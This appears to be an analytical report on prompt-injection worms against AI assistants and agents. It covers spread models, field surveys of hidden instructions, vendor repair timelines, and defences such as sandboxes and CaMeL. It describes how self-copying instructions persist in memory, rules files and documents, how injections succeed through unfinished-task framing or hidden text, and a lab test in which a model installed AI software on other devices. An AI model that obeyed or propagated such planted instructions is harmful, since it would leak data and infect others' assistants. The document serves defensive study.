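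The speed of spread depends on how quickly each infection leads to new ones, as well as on R0. In case B, each infected assistant infects one more a day. Allowing for clean-up, the number of infected assistants would double about every 21 hours at first and grow from one to a million in about 17 days. That is far slower than Slammer and would leave people time to react, if they noticed the worm. But an attacker who began with 10,000 infected assistants would reach a million in about six days.

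The formula overestimates the spread in one respect, because it counts every message as reaching someone new. Most people write to the same colleagues repeatedly, and an assistant that has ignored the text once will often ignore it again.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar formula, with an added factor for whether the infection persists after delivery. The paper applies it separately to each pair of deployment types, because a worm can grow in a mixed population even if it would die out in each group alone. Suppose an infected mail assistant infects an average of 0.5 other mail assistants and 0.8 coding agents, and an infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.8 mail assistants. Each infection would produce only 0.5 more within its own group, but 1.3 more across both. The paper says its worked values do not estimate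 how common such attacks are or predict the damage they would cause.

### Mass compromise with an R0 below 1

An attack with an R0 below 1 can't keep itself going, but it can still reach many victims if the first mailing is large. Suppose an attacker sends the text directly to ten million inboxes. In case A, 10% of the recipients have a suitable assistant and 2% of those assistants follow its instructions, so the mailing produces 20,000 victims and copying adds 5,000. In case C, where R0 is 0.5, the mailing produces 500,000 victims and copying adds another 500,000.

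Spam filters would reduce these numbers. If they stopped 95% of the first mailing, case A would end with 1,250 victims and case C with 50,000, which would still be a mass compromise.

Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, imagines an attacker who spends months collecting addresses and web forms, and waits until most people have an AI reading their messages. He offers no evidence that anyone is doing this. Still, waiting would make sense, because the number of victims from one mailing grows in proportion to the number of connected assistants, and if a small early attack led to a fix, a larger one would no longer work.

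### The projection for OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues used their trials of AgentWorm to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others in every "interaction cycle". At the measured success rates, from 0.40 for Kimi to 0.84 for MiniMax, each infected agent would infect 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle.

They label this figure R0 in their charts, but it covers only one cycle, and an infected agent keeps infecting others until somebody cleans it. If clean-up removes 5% of infections per cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average. They separately calculate that the ratio that determines whether the outbreak grows is then between 21 and 32.

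In this model, a cleaned agent can catch the worm again, so the outbreak settles at a level where new infections balance clean-ups. The infected share is then 1 − *c*/*b*, where *b* = ln(1 + 5 × success rate) and *c* = −ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle). For Kimi with 5% cleaned per cycle, *b* is 1.10 and *c* is 0.051, which gives an infected share of 95%.

| | Kimi (lowest success rate) | MiniMax (highest) |
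|---|---|---|
| New infections per cycle at the start | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Infected in the long run, 5% cleaned per cycle | 95% | 97% |
| Infected in the long run, 50% cleaned per cycle | 37% | 58% |
| Share to clean per cycle to end the outbreak | 67% | 81% |

The last row follows from the same equations, though the paper doesn't give it. With MiniMax, the worm comes close to its final level in seven or eight cycles.

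A cycle has no stated length, so the projection can't give a speed in hours or days. Eight cycles might be eight minutes in a busy group chat or two months among agents that meet once a week. The clean-up rate is equally unclear, since removing 5% of infections per cycle would be a very quick response if a cycle lasted a minute but hardly any response if it lasted a week.

The five contacts are also an assumption, which Zhang's group calls conservative but did not measure. They found that, at the average success rate, the worm dies out with only one contact per cycle and 50% cleaned.

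The finding that about 95% of agents stay infected comes mostly from assuming only 5% clean-up and depends little on the measured success rates. By the same equations, the worm would persist at that level of clean-up even if it succeeded against little more than 1% of the agents it met.

For the same reason, using a single model in each projection matters less than one might expect. If the five models were equally common, the worm would still produce about three new infections per infected agent per cycle. If 90% of agents ran a model that never obeyed the worm's instructions, it would produce 0.3. The worm would then keep spreading if 5% of infected agents were cleaned per cycle, but not if 50% were.

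The model's most doubtful assumption is that nobody fixes the weaknesses the worm exploits. It assumes that agents are cleaned up one at a time, at a steady rate, and that each is then as vulnerable as before. But a new release of OpenClaw could make updated agents immune, as Microsoft's patch did for many of Code Red's targets between July and August. Removing a malicious skill from the marketplace would close one route of infection for every agent on the same day. A per-agent clean-up rate can't represent events like these. The projection is a fair warning about what could happen if OpenClaw's owners were left to deal with the worm one by one, but it isn't a forecast.

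### Who reads whose messages

The projection also assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, much as earlier models did. Agent Smith, a 2024 simulation by Xiangming Gu, Xiaosen Zheng and others, placed a malicious image in one agent's memory and let it spread as agents met in pairs. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that the pairs were random. Prompt Infection, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari (2024), did something similar with text.

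Real contacts are much less even. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped the replies among 17,417 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The top 10% of accounts received nearly half of all replies, and the accounts formed distinct communities. An attack posted by a popular agent would reach many others quickly, while most agents would pass it to few or none. Such a network can help a worm spread early on and then hold it back at the borders between communities.

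On average, each account had replied to about nine others since Moltbook opened, so an agent couldn't keep making five new contacts per cycle for long if only replies counted as contact. But agents may read many posts without replying, and reading is enough for an infection. Protecting the popular accounts may also be hard, because *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which covers the site until 8 February, found no accounts that stayed at the centre of the network from day to day.

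Moltbook is a poor guide to how an attack would spread in offices, where people choose which documents their assistants read. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates this kind of contact. Each simulated person has an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory, and the assistants never communicate directly. An assistant that reads an infected document saves the attacker's instructions in its memory and writes them into documents it produces later. It also sends each new document to the attacker's server, which restores any part of the instructions that the assistant has lost.

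The largest tests had 30 assistants, ran for up to 60 time steps and started with three infected documents. The researchers ran each of four models in three such settings.

| Model | New infections per assistant infected by step 15 | The same for steps 16 to 30 | Assistants infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0.9 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90–100% |
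| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90–100% |

These reproduction numbers are far below the 21 to 32 in the projection for OpenClaw. They are low partly because a group of 30 soon runs out of new victims. They are also based on only 19 to 30 early infections for each model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised Kimi's figure.

The spread was also steady, at about one new infection every two steps, rather than speeding up as the logistic equation predicts. In the main tests, with 3 to 12 assistants, 69% to 100% of the assistants that read an infected document adopted its contents. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. So for these models, limited contact with infected documents slowed the spread more than resistance did.

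Documents can also outlast the infections in the assistants that wrote them. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. The days before clean-up in the mail formula would therefore have to include the time infected documents stay in use. Resetting every assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak, because the next person to open the document could start it again.

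More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the spread. When infections are this uneven, many outbreaks die out early by chance, even with an R0 above 1. If the early average of 1.7 new infections per infected assistant and the measured unevenness held in a large population, an outbreak from one victim would die out about 64% of the time. With ten separate first victims, that chance falls to about 1%, so an attacker who can mail the text to many people at once is unlikely to fail this way.

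The setup in *Share-Borne AI Virus* favours the attacker. The paper used workflows designed so that the infection could in principle reach every assistant, and the attack depended on a server that defenders could block. In a test without the server, on another DeepSeek model, infected assistants left the infecting text out of 32% of their documents at the first hop and about 65% at the next two.

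The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model, so they didn't measure how it would spread among a mixture of models. The tuning was cheap, with fees of less than $2 for GPT-OSS-120B (109 trial runs) and about $200 for GPT-5.6 Luna (4,002 runs), not counting the cost of the model that wrote the attacks. They abandoned a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, so they don't know whether it would have succeeded.

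A smaller experiment gives more reason for optimism. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six coding agents work on a shared project and gave one of them an idea to spread, such as protecting whales or AI supremacy. The idea often spread when the first agent could contact all the others. When it could contact only one, which then had to persuade the rest, far fewer agents adopted the idea. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and the leading models mostly resisted them.

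A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. If warnings worked as well against a mail worm, giving one to just over 80% of assistants would end the outbreak in case B, at least until an attacker found text that got past the warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the danger "real but currently limited".

How readily an agent obeys also depends on the form the attack takes. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a half-finished harmful task and told them only to continue. The agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harm. A worm that arrives as unfinished work could therefore spread faster than suggested by tests in which a stranger makes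 the request.

Wu and colleagues also found that two supposedly separate containers in a public tool for testing coding agents could exchange data over a network they shared by default. An estimate of R0 based only on intended channels would miss such a route. But the researchers supplied the address themselves and used no AI model in that test, so it doesn't show that an agent would have found the route.

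## What attackers gain and what has happened outside the laboratory

An attacker who controls an assistant can do only what its permissions allow. Some assistants can read private data, some can change files, and some can make payments, send messages or delete data. Nearly all give their users advice. These powers are worth different amounts to an attacker, and some become much harder to profit from as the number of victims grows.

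### What each permission is worth

Most private mail has no value to a stranger, so an attacker has to search it for useful items such as a password or news of an unannounced merger. If an attacker stole the mail of 20,000 people and needed ten minutes to search each mailbox, the search would take about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. A language model could do it far faster, and the victim's own assistant can do it for free, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

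Using the stolen material still takes work. An attacker has to find a buyer for a business secret, or negotiate with blackmail victims one at a time. Passwords and access keys are easier to exploit because software can recognise them and try them automatically, which is probably why the Nx attackers looked for them. These credentials stop working once the owner changes them.

An attacker can profit from altering files only if they can predict the result. Måløy's Word attack halved the figures in a report. Doing that at thousands of unknown companies would cause a lot of confusion, but it's hard to see how anyone would make money from it. An attacker could profit from a false bank account number on an invoice, because it works the same way at every company. Planted code also works the same way everywhere, and the attackers of Amazon Q, Nx and Cline got it into official releases. People who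 check invoices, figures or code can catch such changes, and they have more chances to do so when the same change is made in many places.

An attacker can use an assistant that makes payments to steal money directly, but thousands of unexpected payments to one account would attract the payment company's attention, and it might freeze or reverse them. OpenAI's dots also ask the user to confirm each payment. Deleting files earns nothing without a ransom demand, and victims soon notice, so it suits vandals and hostile states better than thieves. Messages sent in the victim's name can defraud the victim's contacts, but any contact who asks about a strange message may expose the attack.

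Manipulating an assistant's advice takes the attacker the least work per victim. Hypothetically, if a seller plants a preference for its product in a million assistants, and one owner in 200 buys something that earns the seller $20, the seller makes $100,000 without having to sort data or sell stolen goods. The buyers may be quite satisfied. The main limit is that buyers must be able to find the seller to pay it, so anyone who reads the planted text can see who benefits.

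### Loud and quiet campaigns

In his essay on a possible prompt injection worm, Miessler describes a loud and a quiet way to use stolen credentials. In a loud campaign, the attacker takes everything at once and perhaps publishes it. Victims notice within hours and start changing their passwords. In a quiet campaign, the attacker uses fewer credentials, more carefully, and victims may not find out for months. This is his opinion, and he gives no data for either period, though NotPetya is a good match for the first description and SolarWinds for the second.

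A mass compromise is hard to keep quiet. Suppose each victim independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing and reporting the theft. The chance that at least one victim reports it is 39% with 500 victims (1 − 0.999^500) and over 99% with 5,000. The SolarWinds attackers reduced this risk by leaving most of their potential victims alone.

Attackers may also gain more from a loud campaign than Miessler suggests, because people often make mistakes when they change credentials in a hurry. Cline's developers deleted the wrong token after a public warning about a single product. If a million people had to replace their passwords in the same week, many would miss some.

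### Hidden instructions on public web pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Software selected pages containing typical injection phrases, Gemini classified each text by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

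The genuine instructions were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so it could have grown from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

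Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give counts. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. With further pages from two search engines for internet-connected machines, they had 15,387 injections to classify. Some had more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections |
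|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Replace the assistant's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, website or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempted thefts targeted the system's standing instructions, and only four targeted other secrets. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in the archive. Visitors wrote only 220, under 2%, in places such as comments and forums. An attacker who doesn't own a popular site would have to post on one as a visitor or break into it to reach its readers.

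The team also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages, to test whether they obeyed instructions in the pages. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published a more alarming survey in March 2026, based on pages the company's own systems had flagged. It classed 14.2% of the cases as attempts to destroy data. But Unit 42 rated each case by the instructions in the text, because it could seldom tell whether an attack had succeeded. A line on a personal website telling AI visitors to delete their database therefore counts as "critical", even if no assistant obeys it. Google would probably have classed many of the same pages as pranks or experiments.

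Some of Unit 42's cases do look like crime. Two sites contained instructions for assistants to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. A fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" contained hidden text meant to make an AI ad checker approve it, and Unit 42 found one page with 24 separate attempts. Unit 42 calls this a "bypass" in a heading, but then says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* similarly describes ten live attempts at fraud, destruction and theft of access keys, but gives no evidence that any worked.

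Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari's team all searched for well-known phrases, a method that catches only clumsy attacks. They would probably have missed a text like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned an AI. Their surveys also left out private mail, where an attacker can choose the victims. The surveys are good evidence that crude injections on public pages rarely aim at theft, but we can learn little from them about what a skilled thief might be sending by email.

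### Businesses that write to an assistant's memory

The companies that Microsoft caught planting memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons had a clear commercial motive. Microsoft's researchers found them by examining links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. Every case involved a real business. Several offered health or financial advice, and one sold security products. Some of the links were designed to save a whole advertisement in the assistant's memory.

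Microsoft counted links, so its 50 examples are attempts that may not have succeeded. Whether an assistant stored the text depended on the product and the date, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported earlier in Copilot. But Microsoft looked only at links in emails, so it would have missed a button on a web page that nobody had emailed. The true number of companies doing this is probably well above 31.

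This is closer to search-engine spam than to burglary, but it is the best evidence so far that people expect to profit from planted instructions. It also fits the economics of advice, since each company could install a button once and wait. A criminal could exploit the same memories without planting any. Microsoft points out that some of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that treats a site as reliable may also treat strangers' comments there as reliable.

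### What the Moltbook figures measure

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, should be a good place to look for injections because its readers are agents and its posts are public. The best-known figure, that 2.6% of posts contain hidden instructions, comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* by Riegler and Gautam (2026) of the Norwegian research institute Simula. They examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found 506 with instructions aimed at AI readers. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all duplicates asking agents to upvote a post and follow an account.

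Other studies have published much larger shares, mainly because they counted different things. The broadest counts are in *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) and *Form Without Function* (2026).

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Explicitly malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal credentials | 1.5% of 228,684 posts |
| Riegler and Gautam | Posts with instructions aimed at AI readers | 2.6% of 19,802 posts |
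| 10a Labs | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.3% of 228,684 posts |
| *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* | Posts with wording that could prompt an agent to act | 18.4% of 39,026 posts |
| *Form Without Function* | Toxic, manipulative or malicious items | 27.6% |

The two figures of about 18% agree only by chance. Most of the posts counted in the first contain manipulative rhetoric, such as flattery or appeals to fear, while the second includes any post that contains an instruction, even a harmless one. A few prolific accounts also have a large effect, and *Form Without Function* attributes a fifth of all the harmful material to ten of them.

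None of these shares measures how many agents obeyed. Riegler and Gautam conclude that manipulation between agents is effective, but they counted only attempts. They also describe the 1.5 million registered accounts as a potential "dormant botnet", although only 8,827 agents in their data had posted anything.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* comes closer to measuring success. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, wanted to see how many real agents would follow a harmless link in a post. Its researchers first made a private copy of the Moltbook feed and tested different posts on their own agents, which ran GPT and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored simple injections but responded better to stories and open questions about subjects such as agent configuration.

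The researchers then published varied versions from several accounts and upvoted some of them with their other accounts. Agents connected to Moltbook check it every 30 minutes by default, so nobody had to ask them to read the posts. In less than a week, visitors from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries opened the link, even though spam pushed each post out of view within minutes.

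But opening a link is normal for an agent, and it gives the attacker no control unless something on the page then compromises the agent. Counting internet addresses also gives only a rough estimate of the number of agents. A researcher at the security company Tenable (2026) had "minimal success" getting Moltbook agents to run a command or reveal details of their computers, although some did share information. Neither test was a controlled experiment, but together they suggest that attracting agents is much easier than controlling them.

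### No known prompt worm in real use

Zenity also saw other agents publish variations of its posts. This is the closest of these field observations to a self-copying prompt, but Zenity doesn't report telling agents to copy the posts or testing whether the copies attracted more visitors. The agents may have just been repeating a popular idea, as people do on social networks.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public report of a self-copying prompt spreading among real users. When OpenAI disclosed its own examples in September, it said it had seen no effects outside simulated tools, according to Cross. OpenAI can observe its own services, but it cannot generally observe OpenClaw agents that run other companies' models.

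News reports about "AI worms" in October concerned a different danger, a worm that would spread by breaking into computers and running a model there, without needing anyone's assistant to follow a hidden instruction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes laboratory tests in which a model installed AI software on other machines. In four of five trials, the large model GLM-5.2 set up a much smaller model on all eight simulated Android devices, through a connection that the researchers had deliberately left open.

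### Why there is so little recorded harm

Researchers have repeatedly shown that injections can steal data from widely used products, yet there is no well-documented case of criminals using them to steal from large numbers of people. Either the attacks pay too little compared with ordinary phishing and password theft, or they happen and few victims can tell.

Google favours the first explanation for the past. Injections used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably, so the attacks weren't worth the effort. The attacks on AI software support this. The criminals behind the fake ClawHub skills and the poisoned LiteLLM release knew that their victims used AI tools, but still chose ordinary malware, which doesn't depend on a model following injected instructions.

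That could change quickly. Google expects more and better attacks, because assistants are becoming more capable and attackers are automating their own work. Miessler also imagines an attacker who waits until more people have connected their email, and that attacker would leave no trace in today's records.

The second explanation is plausible for data theft. An EchoLeak victim would have seen an ordinary answer to a routine question. If a thief later used a password from that mailbox, investigators might well blame phishing because it is so common. Bad advice leaves even less to investigate, because people regularly buy mediocre products even when nobody has tampered with their assistant.

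But poor detection can't explain the lack of every kind of harm, because people notice missing money and deleted files whatever the cause. If assistants had sent thousands of payments to strangers, customers would have complained to their banks and to the vendors. The lack of reported mass harm is therefore good evidence against mass payment fraud or mass deletion so far. It is weaker evidence against data theft and hardly any evidence against manipulated advice. For data theft, low profits still seem the more likely explanation, mainly because criminals who had the chance to use injections chose something else.

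Several kinds of evidence could test this:

| Evidence | If the attacks pay too little | If victims fail to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors search old logs for attacks like EchoLeak | Few matches, mostly from researchers | Matches that no customer had reported |
| Researchers put decoy passwords in mailboxes that only an assistant reads | Nobody tries the passwords | Somebody tries to log in with them |
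| Investigators follow prices on criminal markets | Little demand for working injections | A steady trade in them |
| Vendors start recording what each assistant read and sent | Few new cases | Many new cases, without a rise in attempts |

The log search would be quickest, but only vendors can do it. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Such statements would be more convincing if vendors also published how they checked and how far back their logs went.

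Outsiders could run the test with decoy passwords, but they would need many mailboxes. Suppose researchers kept 3,000 of them for a year, attackers targeted them as often as real ones, and nobody used any of the decoy passwords. The researchers could then be 95% confident that the yearly rate of such thefts was below about 0.1% per mailbox. Across Copilot's 30 million paid seats, there could still be up to 30,000 victims a year.

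## How quickly the flaw can be repaired or contained

A vendor that learns of an attack on its assistant can repair the weakness in three ways, which differ in how many users they protect and how certain the result is.

A change on the vendor's servers reaches every user of a hosted assistant at once. After EchoLeak, Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had already updated its products and that customers did not need to act. This kind of repair suits flaws in ordinary software, such as a filter that misses one way of writing a link.

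An update can fix the same sort of flaw in self-hosted software, but only for owners who install it. After OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw that let a web page take over an agent, between a third and four-fifths of exposed instances still seemed to lack the fix.

Training like OpenAI's with GPT-Red, or a switch to a newer model, makes an assistant less likely to obey hidden instructions. The flaw remains, so whether this is enough depends on the attack. In the invented mail example, case B had an R0 of 5 because one assistant in ten obeyed the text. If a better model cut that to one in a hundred, R0 would fall to 0.5 and the outbreak would die out. The same improvement would help much less against a thief who targets one company and can keep sending it new wordings.

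| Attack | Repair that suits it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves through an image address, as in EchoLeak | A server change that closes the exit | A model that may obey the next email |
| A link takes over a self-hosted agent | An update that owners install | Every copy whose owner doesn't install it |
| A web page plants a false memory | A server change that blocks new entries | Entries planted earlier |
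| Text copies itself through mail or documents | A model change, with a filter for the known text | Infected files, and wordings nobody has tried yet |
| An attacker publishes a poisoned release | Withdrawal of the release and new credentials | Whatever the attacker has already stolen |

Central repair is fast only once the vendor has a fix to send out. On 31 August 2025, Varonis reported Reprompt, an attack that stole data from the consumer version of Copilot after one click on a link. Microsoft patched it 135 days later, on 13 January 2026, according to BeyondMachines. Amazon took 22 days to patch the flaw that let a project folder run commands through Amazon Q, but that patch then had to reach programmers' own machines. Two cases are too few to show how long repairs usually take, and a vendor would presumably move faster if criminals were already using the attack.

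### The Word worm as a test

Microsoft had nearly ideal conditions for repairing the flaw behind Måløy's self-copying attack on Copilot in Word, because it runs the assistant centrally and Måløy supplied videos, instructions and the exact wording of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms it |
| 3 April | First fix: a new version of Copilot's editing feature |
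| 9 April | The original wording no longer works, but a reworded attack with a different task does |
| 8 June | Microsoft asks for more time, and publication moves to 15 July |
| 14 July | Second fix: Microsoft upgrades the model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, with GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, 144 days after his report, with the attack still working |

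The first fix took 28 days, and Måløy bypassed it within six days. The second came 96 days after that and lasted one day. It only changed the model, which could make an attack less likely to succeed but not prevent it, and Måløy needed just one wording that still worked. Copilot also routes work among several models, so this kind of fix has to work on each of them.

Microsoft said in a statement to The Register, quoted by TechRadar, that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". It said it uses several layers of safeguards and keeps strengthening them, but gave no date for a complete fix. It advised customers to install updates, be careful with content from unknown sources and review what Copilot writes.

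The statement and Måløy's account can both be true if "findings" means only the texts he submitted. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the fixes blocked those texts but modified ones still worked. A customer who read only the statement could easily conclude that the attack no longer worked. Installing updates wouldn't have stopped it, since Måløy tested with every current fix in place. A reviewer might catch altered figures but would be unlikely to notice white text on a white page. Willison (2026) was not surprised that no fix covered the whole class of attack.

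Microsoft could permanently repair some of the software around the model. For example, an ordinary program can find and remove invisible text before the model reads it, but an attacker could then move the instructions to an appendix that nobody reads. Copilot can also find a malicious file without the user selecting it, when it searches their OneDrive for sources. Requiring users to pick each source would reduce the number of infections but make Copilot less convenient.

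Customers can protect themselves completely by giving up the feature. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) explains that individual users can turn off Copilot in Word with one checkbox, but that removing its icon doesn't stop the attack.

Måløy also suggests that each generated document include a record of its sources and of the model's edits. The record would let a company that found one bad file trace the documents made from it, but wouldn't prevent an infection. Tracing them matters because switching to a better model doesn't remove infected documents, and another assistant might still obey them.

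### Warnings, command limits and sandboxes

If nobody can make the model reliably ignore hidden instructions, the harness can still limit what happens when it obeys them. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways to contain AgentWorm on four of their five models. They first added warnings to the agent's rules, in three levels, using texts that OpenClaw owners share online. The first level called for general caution. The second added that outside text is data and never instructions, and the third prohibited the agent from changing its rules because of a message, web page or skill.

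| Route of infection | No warning | General caution | Outside text is data | Protect the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The strictest warning clearly helped, but 37% is still high enough for a worm to spread. By the group's equations, with five contacts per cycle and half of all infections cleaned each cycle, infections would level off at about a third of all agents. The rise from 65% to 75% for skills may be due to chance, since each figure comes from 60 trials, though Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation.

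The warnings usually failed because the model read them in the same file as the attacker's text, gave both equal weight, and followed whichever set out more concrete steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning made agents almost immune to their attack, but that attack tried to persuade agents of an idea, whereas AgentWorm looks like routine set-up.

OpenClaw also has controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. One limits or blocks the commands that an agent can run. It stopped the attacker's task in every trial, but the text still reached the rules file in 75% of trials and the agent passed it on in 70%, hardly less than without the control. This is because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool that the control doesn't cover. An owner who relied on this control would have an agent that looked harmless but infected others.

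The sandbox worked much better, reducing AgentWorm's success rate to zero on every route and model. It runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and throws away any file changes when the session ends, so the attacker's text never reached the real rules file. However, the test checked for text saved in the permanent rules, so a sandboxed agent might still repeat an attack within one conversation.

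Blocking lasting changes stops an agent from keeping notes or editing its owner's documents, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure this loss. The owner can allow changes to particular folders, but an attacker's text may then cause changes there too. The control also fails if an attacker can turn it off, as the OpenClaw flaw of January 2026 allowed.

Few owners seem to use these controls. On 27 April 2026, Zhang's group collected every OpenClaw settings file listed in GitHub's public index. Of the 82 files they could parse, none enabled the sandbox, three limited commands, and 51 required a login at the gateway. A login restricts who can connect to the agent, but it doesn't filter messages in a chat the agent already reads.

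The survey's conclusion that no operator uses the sandbox is too strong, because only 14 of the files came from active deployments. If a fifth of all such deployments used the sandbox, a random sample of 14 would still include no sandbox users about 4% of the time, and owners who publish their settings may not be typical. But the survey is consistent with the complaints the researchers found. In one, permanently approving a single harmless command also approved the whole command shell. In another, an owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then loosened the settings.

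Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default. That would protect new owners who never look at the settings, but existing owners would still have to install the update.

### Restricting the agent after it reads outside text

Zha and Wang tried removing individual permissions in one harness. The attack could not spread when the agent had no messaging, though it stayed in the agent's files, and it still spread but did not persist when the agent could not write files. Only removing both permissions prevented both spread and persistence, which left an agent of little use.

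Their alternative keeps the permissions but restricts the order in which an agent can use them. To break the sequence of tainted write, exposed read and risky action, the harness labels any file that may contain an outsider's text, and refuses to show that file to a model that can still take risky actions. Ordinary programs may still check the file. Three more rules cover what this one misses:

- Nobody can change the agent's standing rules while it runs. Changes need a signed update from an administrator.
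- New memories go into a separate store. The harness loads one later only if it fits a fixed format and meets limits on source, authority and age.
- After the model reads an outside email or web page, the harness blocks risky actions or asks for approval until the context is reset or a check outside the model clears the text.

Zha and Wang prove that under these rules no attacker's text can complete the chain. The rules directly forbid each link, so the proof is short and the guarantee depends on four assumptions. The harness must control every exposed read and every risky action. Labels must survive between sessions and stay with a file when somebody renames it. The system must start from a state known to be clean. Only something outside the model may remove a label.

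The first assumption is hard to meet in practice. Wu and colleagues' two supposedly separate containers could exchange data over a network nobody had meant to provide. The proof also assumes that the harness denies risky actions, but the design lets a person approve them, so a user who approves everything out of habit restores the chain.

The defence restricts everyday work. An assistant that has read a stranger's email can still summarise it, but needs approval to answer it. A memory such as "Anna prefers short reports" has to fit a predefined format. Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked all their attacks without disrupting legitimate work, but they tested it on one harness and do not say how many ordinary tasks they tried or how much delay it caused.

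### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, comes closest to the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection. It fixes the structure of a task before any outside text arrives:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program that says which tools to use and in what order.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date from an email.
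3. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before every tool request it checks a policy, which might forbid sending a confidential file to an address found in an email.

An instruction in the email can therefore make the quarantined model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, or about one-twelfth fewer.

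CaMeL can't do some of the tasks that people want from an assistant. It can't simply "do what Anna asks in her last email", because the planning model must not take its steps from the email. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and a strict policy means more questions for the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, predicts that these drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But better planning won't help with Anna's email, because the plan depends on text that the design withholds from the planning model.

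Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. Until there is a reliable way to detect injections, it limits an agent to no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains that an agent that needs all three should work under human supervision, such as approval of its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions like deleting a file as well as sending data out.

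Meta's own example, a mail assistant that reads new messages, searches old ones and sends replies, has all three. Its maker could restrict it to known senders, but it would then ignore strangers' mail and still be exposed to attacks from a colleague's hijacked account. Without access to old mail, it couldn't answer most questions. Asking the user before each reply would limit the assistant least, but approvals can take up a lot of time, as they did for the OpenClaw owner, who spent half an hour a day on them.

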